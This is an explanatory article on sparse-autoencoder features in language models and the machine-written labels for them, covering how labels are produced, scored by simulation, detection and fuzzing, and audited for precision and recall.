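# Machine-written labels for sparse-autoencoder features and the demand that humans understand their tools

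## Sparse-autoencoder features and why language models label them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a large language model to split that activity into parts, called features, that a person might be able to name. A single autoencoder can hold millions of features, too many for any team to examine, so a language model usually writes the label for each one, a short English phrase stating what the feature responds to. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain neural networks by working out what their components do. Much of the interest in this work comes from AI safety, since a model's outputs alone may not show whether the model is deceiving its users.

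### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the numbers, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final numbers into a probability for each possible next token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. It has several hundred entries in a small model and many thousands in a large one.

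In some parts of the network, each entry in an activation is the output of a single neuron. Most neurons respond to more than one kind of thing, so a glossary of neurons is not enough to interpret an activation one entry at a time. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Anyone who sees it fire still has to guess which of the four is present.

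The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out at length. A space with 500 dimensions has room for only 500 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has neurons if each feature gets its own direction, spread over many neurons. However, the features then interfere with one another, so when one is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. Five directions spaced evenly around a flat plane lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 produces a reading of about 0.31 on the direction next to it. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, two of them are seldom active at once, and a ReLU (a function that sets negative numbers to zero) can filter out small amounts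 of interference.

Elhage and colleagues tested this by training tiny networks to squeeze five made-up features into two numbers and recover them. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it began to store more than two, although this made them overlap. The experiment shows that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of the result carries over to real language models.

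Neurons can also become mixed without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common kinds of text, each with its own next token. If the neuron fires for one kind alone, the model predicts that kind perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the mixed neuron. The team had hoped to build language models with readable neurons from the start, but abandoned the idea partly for this reason. That left the option of decomposing an ordinary model's activations after training.

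### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

The decomposition rests on an assumption, that an activation **x** is roughly a weighted sum of a few directions drawn from a long list:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, fᵢ(**x**) is how strongly that feature fires, and **b** is a constant offset. Researchers call the full list of directions a dictionary. It normally has many more directions than **x** has entries. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. When there are more directions than entries, the same activation can be decomposed in infinitely many ways, and requiring that only a few features be active narrows the choice.

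An SAE learns the directions and the firing strengths together. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as an encoder, which computes the firing strengths **z**, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{pre}) + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{pre}$$

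The columns of the decoder matrix are the feature directions. Training adjusts both matrices and the offsets to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{z}\|_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second, the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the firing strengths, and it pushes most of them to zero. Gao and colleagues prefer a variant called TopK, which keeps only the *k* largest firing strengths and sets the rest to zero. TopK drops the penalty, so its loss is just the reconstruction error.

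In a small example, the activation **x** is (3.4, 3.7, 2), the dictionary has five features, the offsets are zero, and *k* is 2. The encoder measures how far **x** extends along each feature's direction.

| Feature | Direction | Encoder output | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 0.62 | 0 |
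| 5 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.44 | 0 |

The decoder computes 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2). The rebuilt activation misses the real one by (0.4, −0.3, 0), so the loss is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. Under the L1 version with λ = 0.1 and the same two features active, firing strengths of 4.95 and 1.95 would minimize the total loss, instead of 5 and 2, because the smaller strengths reduce the penalty by more than they increase the error. Gao and colleagues give this shrinkage as one reason for using TopK.

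In the example, training depends only on the number 0.25. That number would be the same if feature 1 fired only on legal contracts, or if it fired on commas and Welsh place names. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the loss would be just as low with directions no one could read. In an extreme case described by Gao and colleagues, an autoencoder with unlimited features and *k* = 1 could fill the space with directions and rebuild every activation perfectly, yet have no interesting structure.

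Researchers can therefore only hope that sparse reconstruction will produce readable features, and they have to check each one. Some features do turn out to be strikingly readable. One that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. They say they chose this feature because it was easy to test. They also looked for an easily measured quantity that would indicate whether training was going well across a whole dictionary. They found nothing satisfactory and used a mixture of signals instead, the first of which was their own judgment, on inspecting the features, of whether they made sense.

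The assumption of one direction per feature may also be too simple. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) uses a looser hypothesis, that a single feature can occupy several dimensions, as the points of a circle do. An SAE can then lower its loss by tiling the circle with many units, possibly at the expense of learning rarer features. If this happens in practice, some dictionary entries are fragments of a single feature, and labeling each one separately would hide this.

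### A feature before anyone has named it

Training produces a numbered list of features. Bricken and colleagues refer to them by strings such as A/1/2357, which stands for subject model A (the language model under study), training run 1, feature 2357. The feature itself is a direction, in this case 512 numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. To find out what a feature does, researchers run a large body of text through the subject model, record where the feature fires, and look at the snippets where it fires most strongly. The display of these snippets often also lists the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely to come next.

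Suppose the snippets are "please don't stop writing to me", "the phone won't stop ringing" and "he won't stop until he finds it", with the word "stop" highlighted in each. Most people would label the feature "the word *stop*". That label fits every snippet, but it is too broad if the feature doesn't activate on "bus stop" and "stop the car". A more careful reader might write "*stop* after *don't*", which is too narrow because it leaves out "won't". The example is based on a "don't stop" neuron that Leo Gao found in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, during the work for *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later used it in a 2024 post on automatic labelling to illustrate these two ways a label for an SAE feature can be wrong. Gao and colleagues expect over-broad labels to become a bigger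 problem as dictionaries grow, since the features in large dictionaries are more specific.

Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features, lists feature 2447 of a 24,576-feature dictionary for one layer of GPT-2 small. The feature fires on 0.010% of tokens. GPT-3.5-turbo labelled it as instances of the word "stop" in various contexts, and GPT-4o-mini labelled it as phrases about stopping or cessation. Another feature fires on 0.132% of tokens and raises the probability of "anymore" and "nor", as well as odder entries such as "elbows". One of its labels describes persistent actions or events, and the other describes the verb "stop" where something does not cease. The second label is probably more accurate, because "anymore" and "nor" usually follow a negation, but a reader who saw only the first would have no reason to think of "stop".

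### Why people handed the reading over

People have done this work in small studies. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that two of its authors read 30 features from each SAE, looking at the top twenty snippets for each feature, and still expected errors in both directions. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), five raters covered 150 features of one model and seven covered 192 of another. When EleutherAI compared human labels with machine ones, the human labelled 35 features and each model labelled 350.

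For comparison with those numbers, the table estimates how long one person would take to label each dictionary. The estimates assume five minutes per label, which is a guess and not a measurement, and a working year of 2,000 hours. For the two largest dictionaries, the table leaves out "dead" features, which never fire and so need no label. The counts of dead features come from Gao and colleagues.

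| Dictionary | Features to label | Working years for one person |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, the run that Bricken and colleagues studied most | 4,096 | 0.2 |
| One layer of GPT-2 small | 24,576 | 1 |
| One layer of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model | about 131,000 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model | about 12 million | 500 |
| GPT-4 | about 14.9 million | 620 |

At one minute per label, labeling GPT-4's features would still take one person about 124 years of work. A dictionary usually covers only one layer, and a researcher who trains a new one with a different size or sparsity setting gets a new numbered list of features and has to label them all again.

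Labelling only the features that matter for the text at hand would help, but a single page could still require a lot of reading. In the SAEs that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) used in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, fewer than 60 features are active at any one token, so a page of 500 tokens can produce close to 30,000 firings, though many may be repeats. Labelling on demand also doesn't work for searching a dictionary, say for every feature connected with deception, because the labels must already exist.

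Language models can label features quickly and at low cost. EleutherAI found that a model running on a single graphics card writes one label in about three seconds, so the GPT-2 layer that would occupy a person for a year takes it less than a day. EleutherAI put the cost of interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with an open model, compared with around $200,000 using earlier methods. Paulo and colleagues report a cost of $200 to write labels for a million features. At that rate, labeling the GPT-4 dictionary would cost about $3,000.

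Language models began to take over the work of explaining a network's units from people before large SAEs existed. When OpenAI announced *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Bills and colleagues, in May 2023, it explained that manual inspection of neurons does not scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. GPT-4 wrote and graded explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, though OpenAI reported that its explanations were worse than those people wrote. OpenAI presented the work as a step towards automating alignment research. Bricken and colleagues applied the procedure to SAE features later that year, and it has changed relatively little since. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still follows the 2023 method. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which deals with a medical search model, the prompt tells the language model to act as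 an investigator who must read the documents that activate one unit, compare them with documents that do not, and write down what the first group has in common.

The investigator in that prompt is itself a large neural network whose activations nobody can read directly. People who want to understand one such network are relying on another to interpret what they find in it.

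## How a label is written and scored

In the method of Bills and colleagues, GPT-4 reads text that makes a neuron fire and writes a label for the neuron. A second prompt gives GPT-4 the label without the examples, and GPT-4 guesses how strongly the neuron fires on each token of new text. The score is the correlation between these guesses and the real activations. Bills and colleagues labeled neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 6,400 in each of its 48 layers.

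### Writing a label from five excerpts

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) reran OpenAI's labelling step with different prompts and describe the original procedure in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. OpenAI took 60,000 random excerpts from GPT-2's training data, each 64 tokens long, ran them through the model and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron it kept the five excerpts with the highest single activations. GPT-4 therefore writes each label from 320 of the 3.84 million recorded tokens, less than 0.01% of the text, all from excerpts where the neuron fires hardest. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes on the method, that OpenAI chose strongly activating excerpts because they worked better for this purpose than random ones.

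GPT-4 receives each excerpt with one token per line, followed by a tab and the neuron's activation, converted to a whole number from 0 to 10. For the "don't stop" neuron, three of the lines might pair "don't" with 0, "stop" with 9 and "now" with 0. The prompt also includes worked examples that show other neurons' activations with a suitable label for each.

Lee and colleagues thought this format was hard to read and wasted space, since it takes about four times as many tokens as the text alone. They tried four simpler formats, the best of which shows the plain excerpt and then lists the tokens on which the neuron fired strongly. When GPT-3.5 wrote the labels, this change raised the average score on randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. Five of the researchers also rated labels without knowing which prompt had produced them, and their average rating rose from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5. When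 GPT-4 wrote the labels, the differences between prompts were not statistically significant. The simpler prompt was still 2.4 times shorter, and later labelling systems use formats like it.

### Testing the label by simulation

In the second step, GPT-4 acts as the simulator. Its prompt contains the label, a few worked examples and a new excerpt in the same column format, with the word "unknown" in place of every activation. It also includes a warning that most activations will be 0.

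At each "unknown", the procedure takes the simulator's next-token probabilities for "0" through "10", rescales these eleven probabilities to add up to 1, and computes the expected value. If the simulator puts 70% on 0 and 30% on 9, its prediction for that token is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 9 = 2.7. The prediction can therefore be an intermediate value when the probability is split between numbers. Because the simulator doesn't have to generate any text, one pass through the model covers the whole excerpt.

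The last step compares the predictions with the real activations. If *a* is the real activation on token *t* and *s* is the simulated one, the simulation score is the Pearson correlation:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \; \sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the predicted and true activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The score depends on the pattern of the predictions, not their size, so a simulator that predicted 3 wherever the true activation was 9, and 0 wherever it was 0, would still score 1.

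In the text "don't stop now. bus stop", the neuron fires on the first "stop" but not on the second.

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "the word *stop*" |
|---|---|---|
| don't | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 9 | 9 |
| now | 0 | 0 |
| . | 0 | 0 |
| bus | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 0 | 9 |

The real activations average 1.5 and the predictions average 3. The top of the fraction comes to 54 and the bottom to √(67.5 × 108), or about 85.4, so the label scores 0.63. If the test text had ended after the fourth token, the predictions would have matched perfectly and the label would have scored 1. The label is equally wrong in both cases, but the bus stop exposes the error, and whoever chooses the text decides whether it includes one.

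A more cautious label, such as "*stop*, usually after a negation", might lead the simulator to predict 2.7 instead of 9 for the second "stop", which would raise the score to 0.95. Correlation is symmetric, so a label that is too narrow can lower the score as much as one that is too broad. If the neuron fired on both "stops" and the label led the simulator to expect only the first, the score would again be 0.63. Adding 58 tokens on which both columns are 0, to make a full 64-token excerpt, raises the broad label's score from 0.63 to 0.70.

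Most units fire too rarely to be tested on random text alone, even though that is what the model normally encounters. GPT-2 feature 2447, for example, fires on 0.010% of tokens. Ten random excerpts of 64 tokens would contain 0.064 firings on average, and if firings were independent, about 94% of such tests would contain none. The real activations would then all be 0, and the correlation would be undefined because its denominator would be 0. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, for which they mixed strongly activating excerpts, which guarantee some firings, with random ones, where the unit is usually silent. However, random text seldom contains a near miss such as a bus stop, so an over-broad label can still score well.

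Bills and colleagues had a second test, ablation scoring, that looks at what the neuron does to the model's output. It runs the subject model while replacing the neuron's activation with the simulated one. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{AvgJSD}(m(x, n{=}s(x)) \,\|\, m(x))]}{\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{AvgJSD}(m(x, n{=}\mu) \,\|\, m(x))]}$$

Here *m*(*x*) is the model's usual set of next-token probabilities on text *x*, *s*(*x*) is the simulated activation, and μ is the neuron's average activation. AvgJSD is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The score is 1 if using the simulated activations leaves the output unchanged, and 0 if it changes the output as much as using μ does. If the average divergence is 0.02 with the simulated activations and 0.08 with μ, the score is 0.75. The test requires a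 lot of computation, and Bills and colleagues mostly relied on correlation, which they judged a reasonable proxy.

They also worried that GPT-4 might write labels that let another copy of GPT-4 predict activations but meant nothing to a person. To check, they asked people to compare labels, and people preferred the ones that scored higher.

### The scores in 2023

Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about a third of one percent, had labels scoring at least 0.8. OpenAI said that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. In layer 10, the average top-and-random score was 0.147.

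A low score can mean that GPT-4 wrote a bad label, that the simulator misapplied a good one, or that no short label would fit. All three seem to have played a part. People wrote better labels than GPT-4, so its labels were partly responsible. Scores improved slowly as the model writing the labels grew. Larger simulators also did better, but still worse than people given the same task. The third cause is harder to separate from the other two. A neuron that responds to four unrelated things has no good short label, and OpenAI added that a neuron might represent a single concept for which people have no word. Scores also fell sharply as the model whose neurons were being labeled grew, which OpenAI tentatively attributed to later layers being harder to explain.

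A label's score depends partly on how well the simulator can use the label, and results from Lee and colleagues show how much this can matter. They used a version of GPT-3.5 as the simulator because OpenAI's interface no longer gave out the token probabilities that the method needs from GPT-4. They sampled neurons that OpenAI had scored above 0.35 and had GPT-4 label them again with the original prompt. The new labels scored only 0.23 on average. Part of the drop has other causes, since neurons picked for a high score on one test tend to score lower on the next, and OpenAI's own labels had been refined further.

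Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to revise labels. GPT-4 proposed counterexamples to a label, the researchers ran the subject model on them, and GPT-4 rewrote the label based on the activations. For example, if the label is "the word *stop*" but the neuron does not activate on "the bus stop is closed", GPT-4 can narrow the label. In its announcement, OpenAI said that revision raised scores but did not say by how much.

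They also tried labelling directions in the activations of layer 10 instead of single neurons. Starting with a random direction, they had GPT-4 write a label for it. They then held the simulator's predictions fixed, adjusted the direction to correlate better with those predictions, and repeated the process. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The procedure searched for directions with high scores, which makes the result less impressive, and the subject model may make no special use of those directions. The result does show that a layer whose neurons are hard to label can contain other directions that are easy to label.

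### From neurons to SAE features

An SAE finds its directions without using labels, so a good score for one of its features is a more independent result. When Bricken and colleagues applied the method to SAE features later in 2023, they gave the explainer text from across the range of firing strengths instead of only the strongest examples. In 2024 Anthropic used a similar approach on Claude 3 Sonnet, and Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI built an open-source library, Delphi, that runs the whole procedure. *automating interpretability with agents 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls Delphi the current standard for labelling SAE features.

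Neuronpedia stores labels for GPT-2 small's SAE features that GPT-4-turbo wrote using the prompt format OpenAI originally designed for neurons. The label for feature 92 in one of these SAEs begins, "It appears that Neuron 4 does not respond to any specific content". The feature is presumably called "Neuron 4" because the prompt listed three worked examples before it. GPT-4-turbo had received excerpts in which every activation was zero, and Neuronpedia published the model's response as the feature's label.

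Rare features often lack examples. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B in stretches of 256 tokens. For an SAE with about 131,000 features per layer, 15% of the features never fired and 30% fired no more than 200 times. When they used stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used in the SAE's training, only 5% never fired. When they kept the short stretches but used text closer to the training data, only 1% never fired. A feature that never fires in one labelling run may therefore fire on different text or in longer stretches.

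Paulo and colleagues used the open model Llama 3.1 70B as their explainer. It sees 40 examples of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked in the text and their strengths listed afterwards. Bills and colleagues had shown GPT-4 five longer excerpts. Paulo and colleagues tested several ways of choosing the 40 examples. Labels written from the strongest examples are short and specific and describe those examples well, but they often fail where the feature fires weakly. Labels written from examples spread evenly over ten bands of firing strength cover more of the feature's behaviour, but some are too broad to carry much information. For the "don't stop" feature, the first method might give "*don't stop*" and the second "verbs in informal sentences". A test that used only strong examples would miss the first method's failures on weak ones.

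SAE features score significantly higher than neurons in these tests, even when compared only with the neurons that fire most strongly on each token. Larger dictionaries also score higher than smaller ones. The gap between human and machine labels appears to have closed. Paulo and colleagues found that labels by Llama 3.1 70B and the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as human ones. However, the human comparison was small, and both the units and the scorers had changed since 2023.

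### Cheaper ways to score a label

Simulating millions of features takes a lot of compute. If the model's provider does not reveal probabilities for the tokens of a prompt, the simulator cannot use the one-pass method and must handle each token in a separate step. Paulo and colleagues also object that simulation, as researchers usually run it, concentrates on the less than 0.01% of contexts where an SAE feature is on, even though most of the variation in such a feature lies in whether it fires at all. They therefore treat a label as a classifier that should separate texts on which the feature fires from texts on which it doesn't, and four of their five scorers work this way.

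In **detection**, the scorer reads the label and a set of short texts, and predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in each text. With the label "the word *stop*", it should predict yes for "the phone won't stop ringing". It will also predict yes for "meet me at the bus stop", which is a mistake if the feature fires only on the verb. The scorer doesn't have to identify which token the feature fires on, so a label can score well just by getting the topic right.

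In **fuzzing**, the scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and uses the label to decide whether the marks are in the right place. In "don't stop now", a mark on "stop" is correct and a mark on "now" is not. A scorer given the label "the word *stop*" can judge both marks correctly. A label that names the right tokens but leaves out their context can therefore do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both.

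**Surprisal** scoring does not ask the scorer a question. It measures how probable a language model finds a text *x* after reading the label *z*, and subtracts the result for a fixed dummy label *z̃*:

$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde z)$$

If the log-probability of "the phone won't stop ringing" is −30 after the real label and −34 after the dummy label, the difference is 4. A good label should produce a larger difference on texts where the feature fires. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen text where the feature fires has a larger difference than a randomly chosen text where it doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

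**Embedding** scoring treats the label as a search query. A 400-million-parameter model turns the label and each text into lists of numbers, and the method ranks the texts by how similar their lists are to the label's. The score is the same probability as in surprisal scoring. A 7-billion-parameter model did not do significantly better.

The table gives the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each, with Llama 70B as the scorer except in the embedding row. The last column is a rank correlation, which measures how closely each method's ranking of labels agreed with people's. For that comparison, people rated 81 labels against about 700 texts.

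| Scorer | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 in one pass, $18,700 token by token | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | – | 0.34 |
| Embedding | $50 | 0.32 |

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scorer, fuzzing would cost $6,200 and token-by-token simulation $219,100. Even the cheap scoring methods cost much more than writing the labels. According to Paulo and colleagues, Llama can write 100,000 labels for about $20, so checking them by fuzzing costs over thirty times as much. The expense makes it tempting to score only a sample of the features or to use fewer texts for each.

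Across 800 labels, fuzzing scores agreed most closely with simulation scores. Both methods mainly test whether the label identifies the right tokens. Detection, embedding and surprisal agreed with simulation considerably less, and surprisal agreed least with the other methods overall. Fuzzing and detection gave similar results whether Llama or Claude did the scoring, but Claude produced higher simulation scores than Llama from the same labels. This favours fuzzing and detection, the cheaper methods, because a score should depend more on the label than on which model applies it.

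I would not treat the human ratings as a gold standard, however.

Raters chose among four answers, ranging from "not related to the text" to a full description of the activation. None let them report that a label would also fit texts that don't activate the feature, so an overly broad label could get a high rating from them as easily as it gets a high score from a scorer.

How strict detection and fuzzing are also depends on the choice of silent texts. Suppose that one random text in 500 contains "stop" without a negation. In a test with 100 firing texts and 100 random silent ones, the label "the word *stop*" would cause 0.2 errors on average, for an accuracy of 99.9%. If all 100 silent texts were about bus stops and stop signs, the accuracy would be 50%. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of silent examples needs more work. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues find in *Building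 Fast, Evaluating Slow* that simulation, detection and fuzzing scores do not reflect stable properties of the features, because the scores depend so much on choices about the pipeline.

The fifth method, **intervention scoring**, addresses a gap that OpenAI had pointed out in its own work. A neuron that fires on full stops might make the model capitalise the next word, or it might count sentences, and a label based on where it fires cannot distinguish the two. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6.

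For intervention scoring, the subject model continues a set of prompts twice, once normally and once with the feature's activation changed. The scorer then reads each continuation, and the method records how probable the scorer finds the label:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{text with the intervention})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

If the label "words about reputation" has an average log-probability of −20 after the altered texts and −26 after the normal ones, it scores 6. A strong enough intervention would make the model repeat one word forever, which is very easy to describe, so scores are comparable only between interventions of equal strength. Paulo and colleagues measure strength by how much the intervention changes the model's next-token probabilities. They found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores, so some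 features whose activating texts look meaningless have effects that are easy to name. A low fuzzing score alone is therefore a poor reason to discard a feature.

### Newer ways to write a label

*automating interpretability with agents 2* reports that a manual check of Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of a Gemma 2 SAE found problems with 38% of them. Some were too broad or too narrow, some described the input when the feature was about the output, and some were wrong. Newer methods try to reduce such errors by testing labels more rigorously or by training a model specifically to write them.

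*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) tests labels on sentences that closely resemble those that activate a feature but do not activate it themselves. These sentences are the most likely to show that a label is too broad. The paper also divides each label into separate components, so that a feature with two unrelated triggers can have a description of each. The explainer revises the label over several rounds, exploring different revisions as branches of a tree. Ma and colleagues report that the structured format and the revisions both improve the labels, and that the harder test exposes biases in existing methods.

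The search for counterexamples can also be more open-ended. In SAGE, a system by Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), a language model proposes several labels for a feature, designs experiments to tell them apart, and refines the labels based on the results. For the "don't stop" feature, it might write one sentence containing "won't stop" and another containing "don't go" to test whether the feature requires the negation, the verb or both. A related paper, *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026), uses counterexamples written by a language model to test features that supposedly track reasoning. These methods come closer to what a careful person would do, but they take more work for each feature.

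Other researchers fine-tune the explainer, training an existing model further on this one task. Paulo and colleagues suggest using scores as the training signal. That should raise the scores, but it would also reward any quirk of wording that the scorer responds to, so researchers would need to evaluate the trained explainer with a different test from the one used in training.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, train an explainer that never sees the text on which a feature fires. It works from the feature's direction alone. The explainer is a version of Gemma 3, and it starts with the same short prompt for every feature. At a chosen layer, the method adds the feature's direction to the model's activations at several tokens of the prompt:

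$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\bar n\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

Here **h** is the activation before the change, **v̂** is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, and *n̄* is the average length of the activations at those tokens. The constant α, normally 0.2, sets the strength of the change. With α at 0.2 and an average activation length of 50, the method adds a vector of length 10. The later layers process the altered activations, and the model writes a few words that should describe the feature. Natural language autoencoders apply a similar idea to whole activations instead of single features.

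Gemma cannot do this reliably without training. Meng and colleagues collected labels from Neuronpedia, used a language model to select those that were specific and well supported by their examples, and trained the layers after the insertion point to reproduce them. They tested the explainer on features it had not seen, and another language model judged whether each new label agreed with the Neuronpedia one. On 1,000 features that met the same quality standard as the training set, the untrained 27-billion-parameter model's labels agreed 1.6% of the time. Agreement rose to 36.4% after training on 1,500 labels and to 52.3% after training on 48,000. It was generally lower for features from later layers. With 24,000 training labels, agreement was 51.0% at layer 16 and 26.7% at layer 53.

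The trained explainer also works on a second SAE for the same layer without further training, so a researcher who trains a new SAE there would not have to run a large body of text through the model again. The explainer can also describe two features together. When Meng and colleagues inserted one direction for love and enthusiasm and another for coffee, it wrote "love of coffee".

All of the test features had passed a filter for clear patterns and good existing labels, so 52.3% probably overstates how well the method would do on a whole dictionary. Meng and colleagues also note that the figure measures agreement with the Neuronpedia labels, not accuracy. The explainer learned from those labels, which are based on top-activating examples and so are prone to the errors that the new method is meant to avoid. In some cases the explainer's label looks better than the reference, and a judge could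 mark it wrong because the two differ. For example, Neuronpedia describes one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained explainer wrote "forever", and the feature consistently fires most strongly on the token "forever".

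## What a high score shows about a label

A reader who sees a score of 0.9 beside the label "*stop* after a negation" is likely to conclude more than the test supports. The reader might take the score to support any of four claims, and some of these can be true of a label while others are false.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The label predicts where the feature fires | The feature also fires on "quit smoking" |
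| The label predicts where the feature stays silent | The feature is silent on "never stop" |
| The label describes what the feature does to the output | Turning the feature up makes the model write about something else |
| The feature reflects something the model learned | A network with random weights has features that are just as easy to label |

Simulation, detection and fuzzing test the label's claim about when the feature fires. How well they test the claim about when it stays silent depends on which texts are chosen as examples of silence. They provide no direct evidence about the output or about learning.

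### Where the feature fires

Early labels did badly on fresh text even here, where labels ought to do best because explainers work from activating text. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited the labels that GPT-4 had written for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. They counted about 1,700 labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8 (OpenAI had announced just over 1,000) and drew 300 at random. The sample comes from the best 0.6% of all the labels, so it favours the method.

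Huang and colleagues searched a large body of text for places where each neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the neuron's label covered the words it fired on. On average, the label covered half of them, a recall of 0.50. The neuron labelled "days of the week" also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence, and one labelled for reflexive pronouns fired in a sentence about a doorknob.

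The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero as firing, whereas GPT-4 had seen only the five excerpts where each neuron fired hardest. Many neurons are also polysemantic, so 0.50 is probably too pessimistic for the SAE features that researchers label today. But Paulo and colleagues found that SAE labels written from the strongest examples still share the weakness.

### Where the feature stays silent

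In the other half of the audit, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each label and wrote a sentence around each one. The neurons fired on 64% of these sentences, a precision of 0.64. The "days of the week" neuron fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, whose label mentioned the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists, fired on Einstein's name but not on Stephen Hawking's. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored zero, so the real labels did carry information.

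Huang and colleagues calculate how easily a simulation score can miss such errors. Their imaginary neuron fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001", which is wrong for half of what it covers. Five of the ten test excerpts are random, and the mistake can only show up if one of these contains "2001". If a fraction *q* of all excerpts contain it, the probability of that is

$$1-(1-q)^5 \approx 5q$$

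If one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001, the probability is about 0.5%, and the label gets a perfect score the other 99.5% of the time. Among the 300 audited labels, the correlation between F1 and simulation score was −0.1. All 300 scored between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that makes a correlation hard to detect, but within it a higher score did not indicate a better label.

Some labels are too vague to predict when a neuron won't fire. GPT-4 labeled one neuron "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. More than 30% of the GPT-2 XL labels contain the phrase "related to", which is just as vague about what the label excludes. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language. A label in code would make definite predictions, though it would be harder to read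 and might not suit features with fuzzy boundaries.

When a feature doesn't fire on text that fits its label, the cause can also be the feature itself. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested this without using labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They showed GPT-4.1-mini fifteen snippets on which a feature fires and had it write ten new texts of the same kind. They then ran the new texts through the subject model and measured the feature's sensitivity, the fraction of those texts on which it fired. If a feature fires only on harmful requests but has a sensitivity of 0.2, it misses four out of five of them, even though it may look like a detector of harmful requests.

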